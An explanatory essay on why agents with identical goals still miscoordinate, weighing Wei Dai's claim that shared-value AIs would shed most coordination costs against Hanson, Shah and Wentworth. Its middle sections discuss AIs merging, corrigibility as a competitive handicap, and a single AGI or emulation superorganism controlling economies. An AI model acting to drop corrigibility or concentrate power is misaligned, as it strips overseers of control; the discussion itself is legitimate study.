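# Why coordination can fail among agents with the same goals: sharing information, overseeing joint work, and the future with advanced AI

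## What it means for coordination to fail among agents who want the same thing

Coordination means fitting several agents' actions together so that they achieve something as a group. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a department, a firm or an AI system. Groups often coordinate badly because their members want different things, but they can also coordinate badly when every member wants the same thing.

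At a car dealership, the marketing staff advertise particular cars, but the sales staff do not know which ones. A customer calls about an advertised car, the person who answers has never heard of the offer, and the customer buys elsewhere. Everyone at the dealership wanted that sale, and nobody hid anything or slacked off. The two departments sit apart and rarely talk, and even a complete list of the advertised cars would have needed some reworking before a salesperson could use it on the phone. The example comes from Wentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, which argues that such difficulties hold back a good deal of the economy. The dealership's coordination cost is what it spends on meetings, shared lists and managers to prevent such mishaps, plus the sales it still loses.

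### Two games with different troubles

Most discussion of "coordination problems" is about agents with different goals. For example, two rival states might both be better off if neither built more weapons, but each does better by building, whatever the other does. In the table below, each cell gives the payoff to State A and then to State B, with higher numbers better.

| | State B holds back | State B arms |
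|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Talking beforehand does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

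The dealership has a different table. Suppose marketing can advertise a hatchback or a van, and the sales staff have time to prepare for questions about only one.

| | Sales prepares for the hatchback | Sales prepares for the van |
|---|---|---|
| **Marketing advertises the hatchback** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Marketing advertises the van** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither department is tempted to betray the other. If marketing knew what the sales staff were preparing for, it would want to match them, and vice versa. The dealership gets a zero only because each department chooses without knowing the other's choice, a problem one phone call would fix.

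The two cases differ in their Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing only its own action. In the arms race, the only equilibrium is the bad outcome, in which both states arm. At the dealership, both good outcomes are equilibria, so once the staff reach one, none of them has a reason to leave it on their own.

The dealership table is an example of a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same payoff from every outcome. This is the standard formal model of shared preferences, where agents rank all outcomes in the same order, so none gains from another's loss. The model is slightly stricter than a shared ranking because identical payoffs also rule out disagreement about risk. Two managers might agree that ten sales are better than five and five better than none, yet disagree about whether to give up a certain five for an even chance of ten or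 none.

In a common-payoff game of any size, each joint plan has a single payoff shared by all the players, so the plans can be ranked from worst to best. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* points out that no player can gain by abandoning the best plan. Its main result is that finding this plan is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Agents with the same goal may therefore still have great trouble working out what to do.

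The phrase "the same goal" can also mislead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two people who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences and are rivals, while two members of a team that wins or loses the prize together have identical preferences. By the same reasoning, two salespeople on commission who each want "to make the sale" do not share a goal, and neither do two copies of an AI system if each aims to raise its own score. Hammond and colleagues think that humans rarely share objectives exactly, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point, whereas developers can quite easily give several AI systems precisely the same goal. Identical preferences could therefore become common among AI systems.

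Many real situations fall between the two tables. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which each of two agents either makes a query, at a private cost of 0.10, or works locally. If both query, each receives 0.55. If both work locally, each receives 0.35. If only one queries, it receives −0.10 and its partner receives 0.50. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both agents prefer the one in which they query. But querying is risky, and an agent should expect to do better by it only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to query too. If the private cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents are still better off if both query, but each gains by leaving the querying to the other.

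The paper's numbers also let us calculate what would happen if each agent cared about the sum of the two payoffs instead of its own share. Neither agent would then be tempted to leave the querying to the other, even at a private cost of 0.20. At the original cost of 0.10, the confidence an agent needs in its partner would fall from 90% to 30%. Shared preferences alone produce this large improvement, but each agent still needs some confidence in the other. If each expects the other to work locally, both will do so, and both will regret it.

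### What can still go wrong

Three sources of failure survive when preferences are shared: distributed information, uncertainty about what the others will do, and undetected error in joint work.

Distributed information is knowledge spread over several agents, none of whom has a motive to hide it. The marketing staff know which cars are in the advertisement, the sales staff know what callers ask about, and each department would gladly tell the other. But telling takes time, and somebody has to realise it needs doing. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argue that people are systematically bad at this. People focus on dividing up a task and think too little about putting the parts back together, and once they know something, they find it hard to imagine a colleague who doesn't. Specialists have the most trouble because they must also translate for people in other specialties.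 The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the formal theory of teams, which measures how much a group loses when its members don't share what they know.

Agents who all have the facts can still fail to coordinate if they are uncertain about each other. Suppose marketing emails its list and every salesperson reads it. Marketing may not know that they have read it, and so may run a vague advertisement that mentions no car, just to be safe. Everyone knows the list, but it is not common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

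Rules of the road show why coordination can be difficult even when nobody has private information. Driving on either side works as long as everybody picks the same one. Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of this idea on language models, the text-producing programs behind AI chatbots. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described traffic scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without that training.

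A high failure rate like the 77.5% was more or less guaranteed, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the researchers had trained the two models to do opposite things without giving them a chance to settle on a convention first. The test shows that competent agents with a common aim can collide, which is all Hammond and colleagues claim, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. The 5% may be more interesting, since it suggests that similar agents can often match their actions without discussion.

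Coordination can also fail because of error. Suppose the list reaches the sales staff and everyone trusts it, but one of the prices is wrong. At the end of the month, sales of the advertised cars are down. The cause might be the price, the advertisement, the way someone handled the calls, or just a slow month. Overseeing joint work means finding out who did what, whether it is right, and what to correct. Goodwill is not enough for this, because the colleague who typed the wrong price does not know it is wrong and will repeat it in good faith. In machine learning, this difficulty is called credit assignment. When several agents learn at once, it can be unclear whose action produced a good or bad result. Hammond and colleagues add that errors that would be tolerable in one agent can compound across a network of them.

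### Private knowledge, with and without a motive to hide it

The dealership's problem differs from what economists usually mean by asymmetric information, where the person who knows more may also have a reason to lie. In George Akerlof's classic example, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not. Sellers of good and bad cars would both say their car is good, so the buyer cannot take either at their word, and a good car may go unsold. The sales staff at the dealership would believe the marketing staff at once, and their only problem is that nobody told them.

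Strictly speaking, "asymmetric information" describes only who knows what, whatever their motives. Brandts and Cooper (2025) study a game in which two agents know something that their manager does not, and they list the agents' opposing preferences as a separate feature. Hammond and colleagues use "information asymmetry" both for agents with a common goal and for agents with competing ones. This usage is legitimate, but it covers two problems with different remedies. A buyer who cannot trust a seller needs an independent inspection or a guarantee, while colleagues who trust each other need a way to communicate, some time, and a format that both can read. It is clearer to keep "asymmetric information" for private knowledge that its holder may have a motive to hide or misreport, and to use "distributed information" for knowledge that nobody wants to hide.

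Asymmetric information in this narrower sense underlies the principal-agent problem. This is the loss that arises when someone (the agent) acts for someone else (the principal) but has different aims, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. For example, a salesperson might steer customers towards whichever car pays the best commission. If the salesperson wanted exactly what the owner wants, the problem would disappear, and so would the need for much of the monitoring and incentive pay that firms use to contain it.

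In *Why organizations fail*, a survey of the economics of failed organisations, Garicano and Rayo (2015) similarly argue that people fail to act together either because they do not want to or because they do not know how to. They attribute the second kind of failure to limited time, limited ability to calculate, and the difficulty of making oneself precisely understood. Most of the survey nonetheless concerns incentives. The blog post *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010) criticises the same imbalance in the wider literature, and notes that highly motivated people often fail completely to organise themselves. How much economists have written about each problem is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

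It can be hard to tell whether an actual disaster was a failure of coordination or of incentives. Wentworth lists the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a case in which American agencies together had all the information they needed but failed to combine it in time. Garicano and Rayo see an incentive problem in the same failure. An FBI field agent had to choose between pursuing leads that would help solve his own assigned cases and working with others on broader patterns, and the bureau's decentralised organisation favoured the former. Both accounts can be true, but they differ on what would have happened if every official had cared only about stopping the attacks. That kind of question matters for a group of AIs with one goal.

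### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The report is mainly about AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps, alone or alongside other such models. It classifies their failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and, if so, how closely their objectives agree.

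| Is cooperation wanted? | The agents' objectives | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Partly shared, partly opposed | Conflict |
| Yes | Completely opposed | None: one side's gain is always another's loss |
| No | Any that let the agents work together | Collusion |

Miscoordination occurs when agents with a clear common objective fail to match their behaviour to it, and one can measure it by how far they fall short of the best joint result. The driving test is an example. Conflict, used more broadly than usual, is any outcome among agents with partly opposed aims that could be improved for one without making another worse off. The arms race in the first table and overfishing are both examples. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from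 collapse only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to prevent. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the German petrol market, where profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

The border between miscoordination and conflict is not sharp. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that two self-driving cars on one road have nearly identical goals, since a crash would harm each car far more than overtaking could benefit it. According to *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, agents with almost the same ultimate goals may still behave like agents with conflicting interests if they have different information.

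Hammond and colleagues regard miscoordination as the simplest of the three failures, and they expect it to shrink as AI systems become more capable. Agents with the same preferences who can talk can easily coordinate if one announces what it will do and the rest follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. They expect trouble to persist mainly where talking is too slow, as in split-second decisions, where it takes too many resources, or where complexity or privacy gets in the way. They also warn that agents must recognise when they need to coordinate, which is not always obvious in unfamiliar settings. Conflict and collusion may instead get worse, because more capable agents with rival aims may do more harm to each other or to everyone else.

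The remedy works perfectly for the ambulance. It helps less at the dealership, where somebody first has to notice that the sales staff are missing something, and even less with a wrong price that everyone believes. Advanced AIs might avoid these difficulties too, by copying themselves, sharing memories and exchanging messages far faster than people can. On one view, most of the effort groups now put into coordination is needed because their members have different values, and AIs with one goal would not need it. On another view, much of the effort goes into dealing with scattered knowledge, doubt about what others will do, and mistakes that are hard to find, and a common goal would leave these problems largely in place. People on both sides can accept that shared preferences help, but they disagree about how much effort coordination would still take.

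## The view that shared values would remove most coordination costs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the future of AI, thinks that most coordination costs in the real world come from differences in values. If so, agents with the same values would coordinate far more easily than people do. Dai has described two ways AIs could come to have the same values. AIs with different goals could merge into a single agent, or one AI could make many copies of itself, which would share its goals from the start.

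### Merging

Two companies that could help each other can either trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but more people in the bigger company act on someone else's behalf and need watching. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs would face the same choice, but that merging would work better for them. Two AIs could build a third whose goal combines theirs, then transfer everything they know and own to it. They would have to check during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal, but they wouldn't need to watch anyone afterwards.

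To see what combining goals means, suppose each AI has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much the AI wants it. The merged AI maximises a weighted average of the two:

U = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

Here w is the weight on A's wishes, between 0 and 1. In the arms race from the previous section, a state that arms alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If AIs ran the two states and merged with equal weights, the new agent would value mutual restraint at 3, one-sided arming at 2 and mutual arming at 1, so it would arm neither state. But if w were above 0.75, the merged agent would prefer to arm A alone. The two AIs must therefore settle the weight before they merge, and they might not agree.

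A real merger might not follow the formula above. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two AIs, each rational by the standards of decision theory, may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. Another complication is that nobody can read a utility function out of today's AI systems, which are neural networks. Dai's answer is that AIs with cleanly separable goals would outcompete the others because they could merge. This assumes that such AIs can be nearly as capable as the rest, which nobody has shown.

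Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, draws two conclusions from the possibility that AIs could merge. The first is that preserving our legal institutions would probably not protect us, because AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This is an objection to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. The second concerns corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them. It seems that a corrigible AI could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible to somebody else, so corrigibility would be a handicap if merging is a large competitive advantage.

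### Copies that can ask each other

Dai's other argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any job a person can. It does not depend on merging or utility functions. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) begins with the reasons for companies to grow. A big company spreads its fixed costs over more customers, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because they stop overcharging each other.

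For example, suppose one company makes a battery for $20 and another turns it into a lamp at no further cost. Neither has a rival. A hundred people would take a free lamp, and each $1 increase in price loses one buyer. The battery maker earns most by charging $60, the lamp maker then does best to charge $80, and 20 people buy. Together the companies make $1,200. If they merged, they would treat the battery as costing $20, sell the lamp for $60 to 40 people, and make $1,600, so both the owners and the customers would gain.

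Companies nevertheless stop growing at some point because, according to Dai, coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved and eventually cancel the gains from size. Dai argues that staffing a company entirely with AGIs that are "intent-aligned" to the chief executive, meaning that they try to do what the chief executive wants, "would eliminate almost all of the internal coordination costs". By this Dai means the costs caused by differences in values, such as monitoring and auditing, principal-agent problems, office politics, and deals lost because people can't trust what they hear. Without these costs, companies could grow much bigger, and Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy.

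Dai's list also includes bad Nash equilibria in general. This is too broad, because the querying game in the previous section still had a bad equilibrium when both agents cared only about their combined payoff. A more important question is whether value differences account for "almost all" of the costs inside a company.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that AGI workers would still have different information. Dai replied that the post was about asymmetric information, not distributed information. A monopolist who knew what each customer would pay could charge each one a penny less, and no worthwhile sale would be lost. But customers who expected this would all claim to value the product very little. Copies of one AGI have the same values, so they "can just ask each other to honestly tell them whatever information they need". Moving information between copies would still have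 some technical cost, but Dai expected it to be much smaller.

Shah was unsure at first because he had found that a large company's plan was too big and complex to understand easily. By the end of the exchange, he was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than other coordination costs. Dai still had some doubts because Hanson had written in *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents can coordinate poorly even when their values match perfectly. Neither Dai nor Shah offered measurements, so their agreement is not strong evidence.

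The reasons economists give for the limits of large firms support Dai only in part. Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* repeats four that a review attributes to the economist Oliver Williamson. Two clearly involve conflicting aims: senior managers become less accountable to staff and shareholders, and large firms find it hard to offer strong performance pay. The other two are that employees struggle to understand the purpose of the company's activities, and that information becomes distorted as it passes through layers of management. Some of that distortion is surely deliberate, since people like to send good news upwards, but an honest manager who condenses ten reports into one page will also leave out something that mattered.

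### Other versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued much of this in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the modules of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole, so the system could avoid "a sizeable chunk of the inefficiencies arising from agency problems". It could also keep secrets better, because a competitor would have no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. Bostrom's claim is more modest than Dai's. He writes that an AI might escape some of the disadvantages of size, but he does not suggest that one AI would be the best way to run an economy.

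Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a different kind of artificial worker, the whole brain emulation, which is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. A self-interested emulation would object to this. Once copying had driven wages down to the cost of computer hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

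Shulman also addresses a problem that Dai's post passes over quickly, which is that copies start out identical but may come to want different things as their experiences differ. In Shulman's scheme, the group tests an emulation's loyalties thoroughly before copying it, and each copy agrees to be deleted before its values have time to drift. A fresh copy from the same saved state then takes over. This works well for short tasks. For longer ones, Shulman suggests saving a new version after the emulation has learned what it needs. But if learning the job takes a year, the emulation's values could change in that time, so the group would have to test it again.

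Dai thinks AGIs would have an advantage over emulations here. The best emulation for one task may come from a different person than the best for another, so a superorganism must choose between having the best workers and having workers who agree. Copies of an AGI could specialise and, in Dai's view, would probably keep their common values. Dai gives no evidence for this claim, and much depends on it, since an economy run by one AGI would need an enormous number of specialists.

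Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, describes such a company in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot supervise 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. An AI version of him could replace all the managers with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and answer every customer. Patel sees no principal-agent problem in this company, because every employee works only towards Google's profits. A central AI would also absorb what the copies learn, and the AIs would exchange their internal numerical representations without putting them into words. Patel expects this to result in "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

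That last claim goes well beyond Dai's argument that shared values would remove one large class of costs, because Patel expects technology to remove most of the communication costs too. If Patel is right, his automated firm would coordinate very well, but only partly because of shared values. He puts the chance that his essay roughly describes future AI firms at 25%. He also sees a reason to keep some messages short, since having to compress knowledge into a few words can force the sender to work out what matters.

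Patel also expects one principal-agent problem to get worse, because the AIs running the company would know everything about it and the human shareholders almost nothing. Shared values among the AIs do not help unless the AIs also share the values of the people they work for. Dai's example meets this condition by assuming that all the workers are aligned to the chief executive.

### Selection for minds that coordinate

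Dai has a more general argument for readers who doubt that AIs will merge. Evolution produced only a small range of possible minds. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will eventually produce a much larger range, which is bound to include minds far better at coordination than ours. Coordinating well is a competitive advantage, so designers will aim for it, and the AIs that have it will tend to win. Dai accepts that designers might have to trade some of this ability for something else they want, but does not expect that to happen without a specific reason.

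A critic might answer that selection often rewards selfishness, because an animal that benefits from cooperation without contributing can leave more offspring than one that contributes. Dai responds that the agents that selection favors would have some way of making sure that cooperation is mutual, such as building a successor that both sides have checked. That would address freeloading, but only if such checking is feasible.

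The argument also supports Dai's main claim less than it may seem to. Competition would reward any improvement in coordination, including clearer messages, better memory and quicker detection of mistakes. If future AIs coordinate very well, it might be because a common goal had not solved these problems and so designers spent years working on them.

### The divisions argument

Dai's most interesting reply to Shah allows that communication costs may be large. In it, Dai borrows a comparison from Hanson, who imagines a dozen separate firms and then one big firm with a dozen divisions. Each division keeps its own accounts, and its manager has the same incentives as the head of a separate firm. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone. Hanson wonders why large firms don't work like this, since profit figures suggest that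 the biggest would do better if they split up. He suspects that chief executives could run firms this way but won't, because someone who mostly leaves the divisions alone has little to do, and it is hard to justify paying that person more than the division managers.

Dai argues that a company with fully aligned workers and managers could adopt this arrangement. If the divisions would make M as separate firms, they would still make M inside the company. The chief executive would intervene only when the expected gain was positive, for instance by having the battery division charge the lamp division $20 instead of $60. The company would therefore make at least M. Communication costs might leave little room for useful intervention, but they could not make the company do worse than a market.

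Economists know this reasoning well because it seems to prove that one giant firm should already run everything. Williamson (2018), in the online text of his 2009 Nobel lecture, describes a firm that buys its supplier, lets it operate exactly as before, and steps in only when coordination would bring a net gain. Such a firm "can never do worse" than the two separately. If this worked, the firm could do the same with every other company. Williamson argues that it fails because it depends on four promises that the parties cannot reliably enforce. The last column of the table shows what would happen to each promise if everyone had the same goal.

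| The promise | How it fails in a human firm | With a shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer lets the supplier keep its net earnings | The buyer controls the accounts and can shift earnings to itself | Nobody gains by shifting them |
| The supplier takes care of equipment that the buyer now owns | Neglect comes to light late and is hard to prove | The supplier wants to take care, but can still make mistakes |
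| The buyer intervenes only when it expects an overall gain | The buyer can misdescribe the situation to suit itself | The buyer has no motive to mislead, but can misjudge |
| The buyer reveals and shares the gains from intervening | The buyer can understate them | It no longer matters who gets them |

This is good support for Dai. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, interprets the puzzle in much the same way, as a problem of incentives and of promises that managers cannot commit to keeping. So a leading explanation of why firms don't grow to include the whole economy rests on conflicting aims, and shared values would remove those conflicts.

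Shared values would not remove the mistakes in the last column. The claim that the company can never do worse fails if the chief executive often expects gains that do not arrive. The economist Arnold Kling, in a discussion that Hanson reports, suggested that chief executives are biased towards thinking they can beat decentralised decisions. An AI that wanted only the good of the company could have the same bias. The claim therefore holds only if the company has both shared values and a chief executive with good judgement, or at least one who knows when to leave things alone.

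A good headquarters may also intervene often. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes a study of 528 units in a European financial services company across 13 countries. In functions such as IT or personnel, units carried out the company's strategy better where people saw headquarters intervening often. Foss and his coauthors suggest that frequent intervention makes priorities clear. The study relied on surveys in one company, and a strategy that is carried out well may still be a bad one. But if the explanation is right, a headquarters is useful partly because it tells willing people what it wants, and divisions left alone would lose that guidance.

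Shah raised a different objection. In a market, firms that do a job badly tend to fail, and everybody can see which ones survived. Divisions of one company survive or fail together, so the company can't use survival to tell which divisions do their jobs well. Shah guessed that the effect was small. Dai replied that each division could keep separate accounts, and that the company could close any division whose losses exceeded its benefits to the rest, but conceded that those benefits might be tricky to judge. Shah explained that he had been picturing divisions with no competitors, where even an inefficient one could not be replaced, but he was not sure that things would turn out that way.

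The lamp example suggests that the objection is stronger than either of them thought. The battery division charges the lamp division exactly what a battery costs to make, so that the company gets the gains from merging. The battery division's accounts therefore show zero profit whether it works well and makes batteries for $20 each or wastes materials and makes them for $30. This can happen without anyone lying, because the division may believe that $30 is the lowest possible cost. A rival selling the same battery for $20 would expose the waste. The company could run two competing battery divisions, but it would then pay the fixed costs twice, and saving fixed costs was one of the reasons for growing.

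Patel accepts a limit of this sort. Drawing on an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that planning inside a firm can beat the market in the short run but needs a slower outside test, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that grows too large may drift from what its customers want without noticing. Patel therefore does not think one firm will inevitably absorb the economy.

At most, the divisions argument shows that integration does no harm. Suppose perfect coordination would produce 100 and a market of separate firms produces 60, because knowledge is scattered and mistakes go unnoticed. A company that copies the market will produce at least 60. It might produce 61, which beats the market but is still 39% less than what was possible. Beating the market is enough to support Dai's conclusion that a single AGI would be the most efficient owner of everything. But the claim that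 shared values would remove most coordination costs is true only if the result is close to 100, and the divisions argument gives no reason to expect that.

### If the view is right

A small advantage over the market could still change who controls the economy. Dai thinks some countries may anticipate this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps aligned to a supreme leader or a small group. Countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage. Dai also expects competition to favour a single AGI over an economy of many specialised AI services, which the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed as the more likely future. Separate services would probably have principal-agent problems with each other that a single AGI would not have.

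Shah agreed that power could become centralised but worried mainly about governments, since existing laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful. Dai doubted that those laws would last, because they exist partly to prevent inefficient monopolies, and mergers between monopolies would now make the economy more efficient. Dai acknowledged that some voters would still oppose so much concentrated power. Shah also asked what forces an inefficient country to change, since countries, unlike companies, do not go bankrupt. Dai replied that such a country would slowly lose resources and bargaining power even if nobody attacked it.

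Shulman argues that superorganisms could staff a whole army, police force and civil service with copies that hold the same values, and that regular resets would keep the copies loyal. Rival superorganisms could enforce treaties by embedding joint inspection teams in each other's territory, and could eventually form a "singleton", a single authority that settles the world's most important questions. Shulman thinks a singleton could protect a liberal constitution, prevent a ruinous race among emulations, or make a totalitarian state permanent.

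Dai draws a parallel with the Soviet economy. When it looked as though it might outperform the West, many people in Western countries favoured central planning, and some intellectuals had favoured it earlier on theoretical grounds alone. This suggests that countries would feel pressure to copy a successful AGI-run economy. Dai admits that the same history is also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory.

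## The view that shared values leave much of the problem in place

Robin Hanson wrote in *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and that many other factors also influence coordination. He was responding to the argument that competition would favour groups of like-minded emulations. Later, in an online discussion, he called the claim that AI is vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face". Dai quoted the earlier sentence to him and asked what the other factors were. By Dai's account, Hanson never answered, and Dai could not find where he had listed them.

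Some of Hanson's earlier writing suggests what he may have had in mind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 online argument about how quickly AI could improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that people cooperate partly because evolution gave them a sense of honour and loyalty, and that truly selfish people would have to spend vastly more on policing each other, if their economy survived at all. Hanson replied that they would spend only somewhat more, and that large-scale coordination would be just as easy for them because it "depends crucially on institutions" such as property rights.

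If Hanson is right, making everyone much more selfish would raise coordination costs only a little, which suggests that values matter less than Dai thinks. But making everyone much less selfish could still lower those costs a lot. Property rights and contracts take a lot of resources to enforce, and a group with one goal might need few of them. Hanson argues that good institutions can make up for bad values, but this doesn't imply that people with the same values would need the same institutions as people with different values.

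In the same debate, Hanson observed that conglomerates, which own businesses in several industries, typically have inefficient and inflexible internal prices. This could be a problem of values or of information. A division might overcharge its sister divisions to make its own accounts look good, or it might charge the wrong price because nobody knows what the product costs. Hanson also doubted that early copies of a person would cooperate closely, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. That is a reason to doubt that copies would keep the same values, so it doesn't help show that agents with the same values would coordinate badly. Other people have made most of the case for Hanson's sentence.

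### A plan too big to explain

Rohin Shah had trouble understanding a large company's plan, but not because his goals differed from the company's. He added that even if all employees were aligned with the company, it might be most efficient for them to understand only part of the plan, because explaining it in full could be very expensive.

If each of a company's 10,000 employees needed 40 hours to understand the whole plan, that would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person. Some of that work would have to be repeated whenever the plan changed. The company might sensibly explain only a small part of the plan to each employee. But then an engineer could spend a month on a feature that another team is about to make unnecessary. The company would lose that month's work even though both teams wanted the same thing.

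Shah later conceded that principal-agent problems are significantly larger, after Dai mentioned *Firm Inefficiency*, a post in which Hanson lists ways that firms waste resources. Dai thought that all or most of the items resulted from differences in values, so Hanson's own list seems to count against his sentence.

Dai claimed that shared values would remove almost all coordination costs. Conceding that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than everything else doesn't establish that. If they caused 70% of a company's coordination costs, the other 30% would remain when they were gone. A list of known inefficiencies may also miss many failures of information. Somebody may eventually find out that an employee misled the boss and complain, but nobody may notice that two employees who could have helped each other never met.

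### Finding the right person

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more confident than Shah that information is the main problem. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* starts with the car dealership and several other cases in which people would be happy to work together but don't. For example, biologists have large datasets that are hard to analyse. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, probably have good methods for very similar problems and would enjoy using them on something new, but the two groups hardly ever talk.

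Wentworth sees three obstacles in these cases. People have to find the right person to talk to, reach that person, and understand each other. A small doily company can be fairly sure that some of the 300 million people in the United States would love its doilies, but it doesn't know who they are. If it finds them, it still has to get their attention. Biologists and econometricians who did meet would use different words for the same things, much as the American army and marines had incompatible radios when they invaded Grenada.

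Discussions of coordination often use problems that a dictator could easily solve. If two people want to meet in New York but can't communicate beforehand, a dictator could declare that everyone in this situation should go to the Empire State Building at noon. Wentworth argues that a dictator would be much less useful to the biologists. If ordered to collaborate with econometricians, they still wouldn't know whom to call. The dictator could name one website as the official place to ask questions, but the site would work only if it could get each question to somebody who knew the answer.

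This matters for AIs that share a goal because a dictator whom everyone willingly obeys doesn't have to deal with conflicting values. Anything that would still be difficult for such a dictator would also be difficult for a group with shared values.

Finding the right person also quickly gets harder as a group grows. In a group of 150, each member could spend a minute with every other member in about two and a half hours. In a company of 200,000, this would take each employee more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work. Wentworth thinks people evolved to coordinate in groups closer to 150, whose members regularly talked face to face. As cheap communication lets people deal with many more strangers, he expects these problems to limit more of what they could achieve.

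A search engine or a good manager can shorten the search only if someone knows there is something to look for. The biologist may have no idea that econometrics is relevant. Nobody can make a rule in advance for every possible collaboration either, because there are too many and most would happen only once. In such cases, Wentworth says, a third party has to look for opportunities, and introducing the people afterwards is relatively easy.

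One commenter objected to the word "usually" in Wentworth's title. Failures of information almost always come mixed with disagreements about goals and doubts about whether others will do their part, and the commenter thought the disagreements and doubts caused the failures. For instance, a salesperson who expects colleagues to steal customers won't keep a shared customer list.

Wentworth replied that mistrust and poor information both arise because people now deal with more people, and with each of them less often. Someone who will never see you again has less to lose by cheating you. You also have less time to learn how that person works, so you rely on job titles and other rough labels. Wentworth believes that most coordination problems could be solved by putting the right two or three people in a room for a day, and that most of these people would like to talk.

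Wentworth is clearly right about the biologists, since mistrust can't keep apart people who have never heard of each other. Inside a company, the commenter may be right as often as Wentworth. Neither counted cases, and Wentworth's "usually" rests mainly on his theory about which problems are becoming more common. But if he is right about the common cause, shared values would fix the mistrust without giving people any more time for each other.

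AIs might also have trouble understanding each other. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs of different designs each learned what an apple is, their thoughts about it would effectively be in different languages. Hanson expected commercial developers to agree on common standards, as they often do with other software. Different AIs might have this problem even if their developers gave them the same goal, though fresh copies of one AI would not.

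### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that a lot of useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A foreman knows that one machine is free on Tuesday afternoon, and a buyer knows that a supplier is running late this week. Nobody has all this knowledge, and Hayek thought no central planner could collect it.

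If the planner asked for every such fact, there would be too many to use, and many would be out of date by the time they arrived. Summaries would leave out the free machine. Hayek's solution was to let the people on the spot decide. These people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can get much of that from prices.

Suppose a copper mine floods and the price rises from $4 to $6 a pound. A lamp maker who can easily use aluminium instead will switch, while a cable maker who would lose a lot by switching will keep buying copper. The remaining copper therefore goes to the buyers who find it hardest to replace, although nobody has listed them and most buyers may never hear about the flood.

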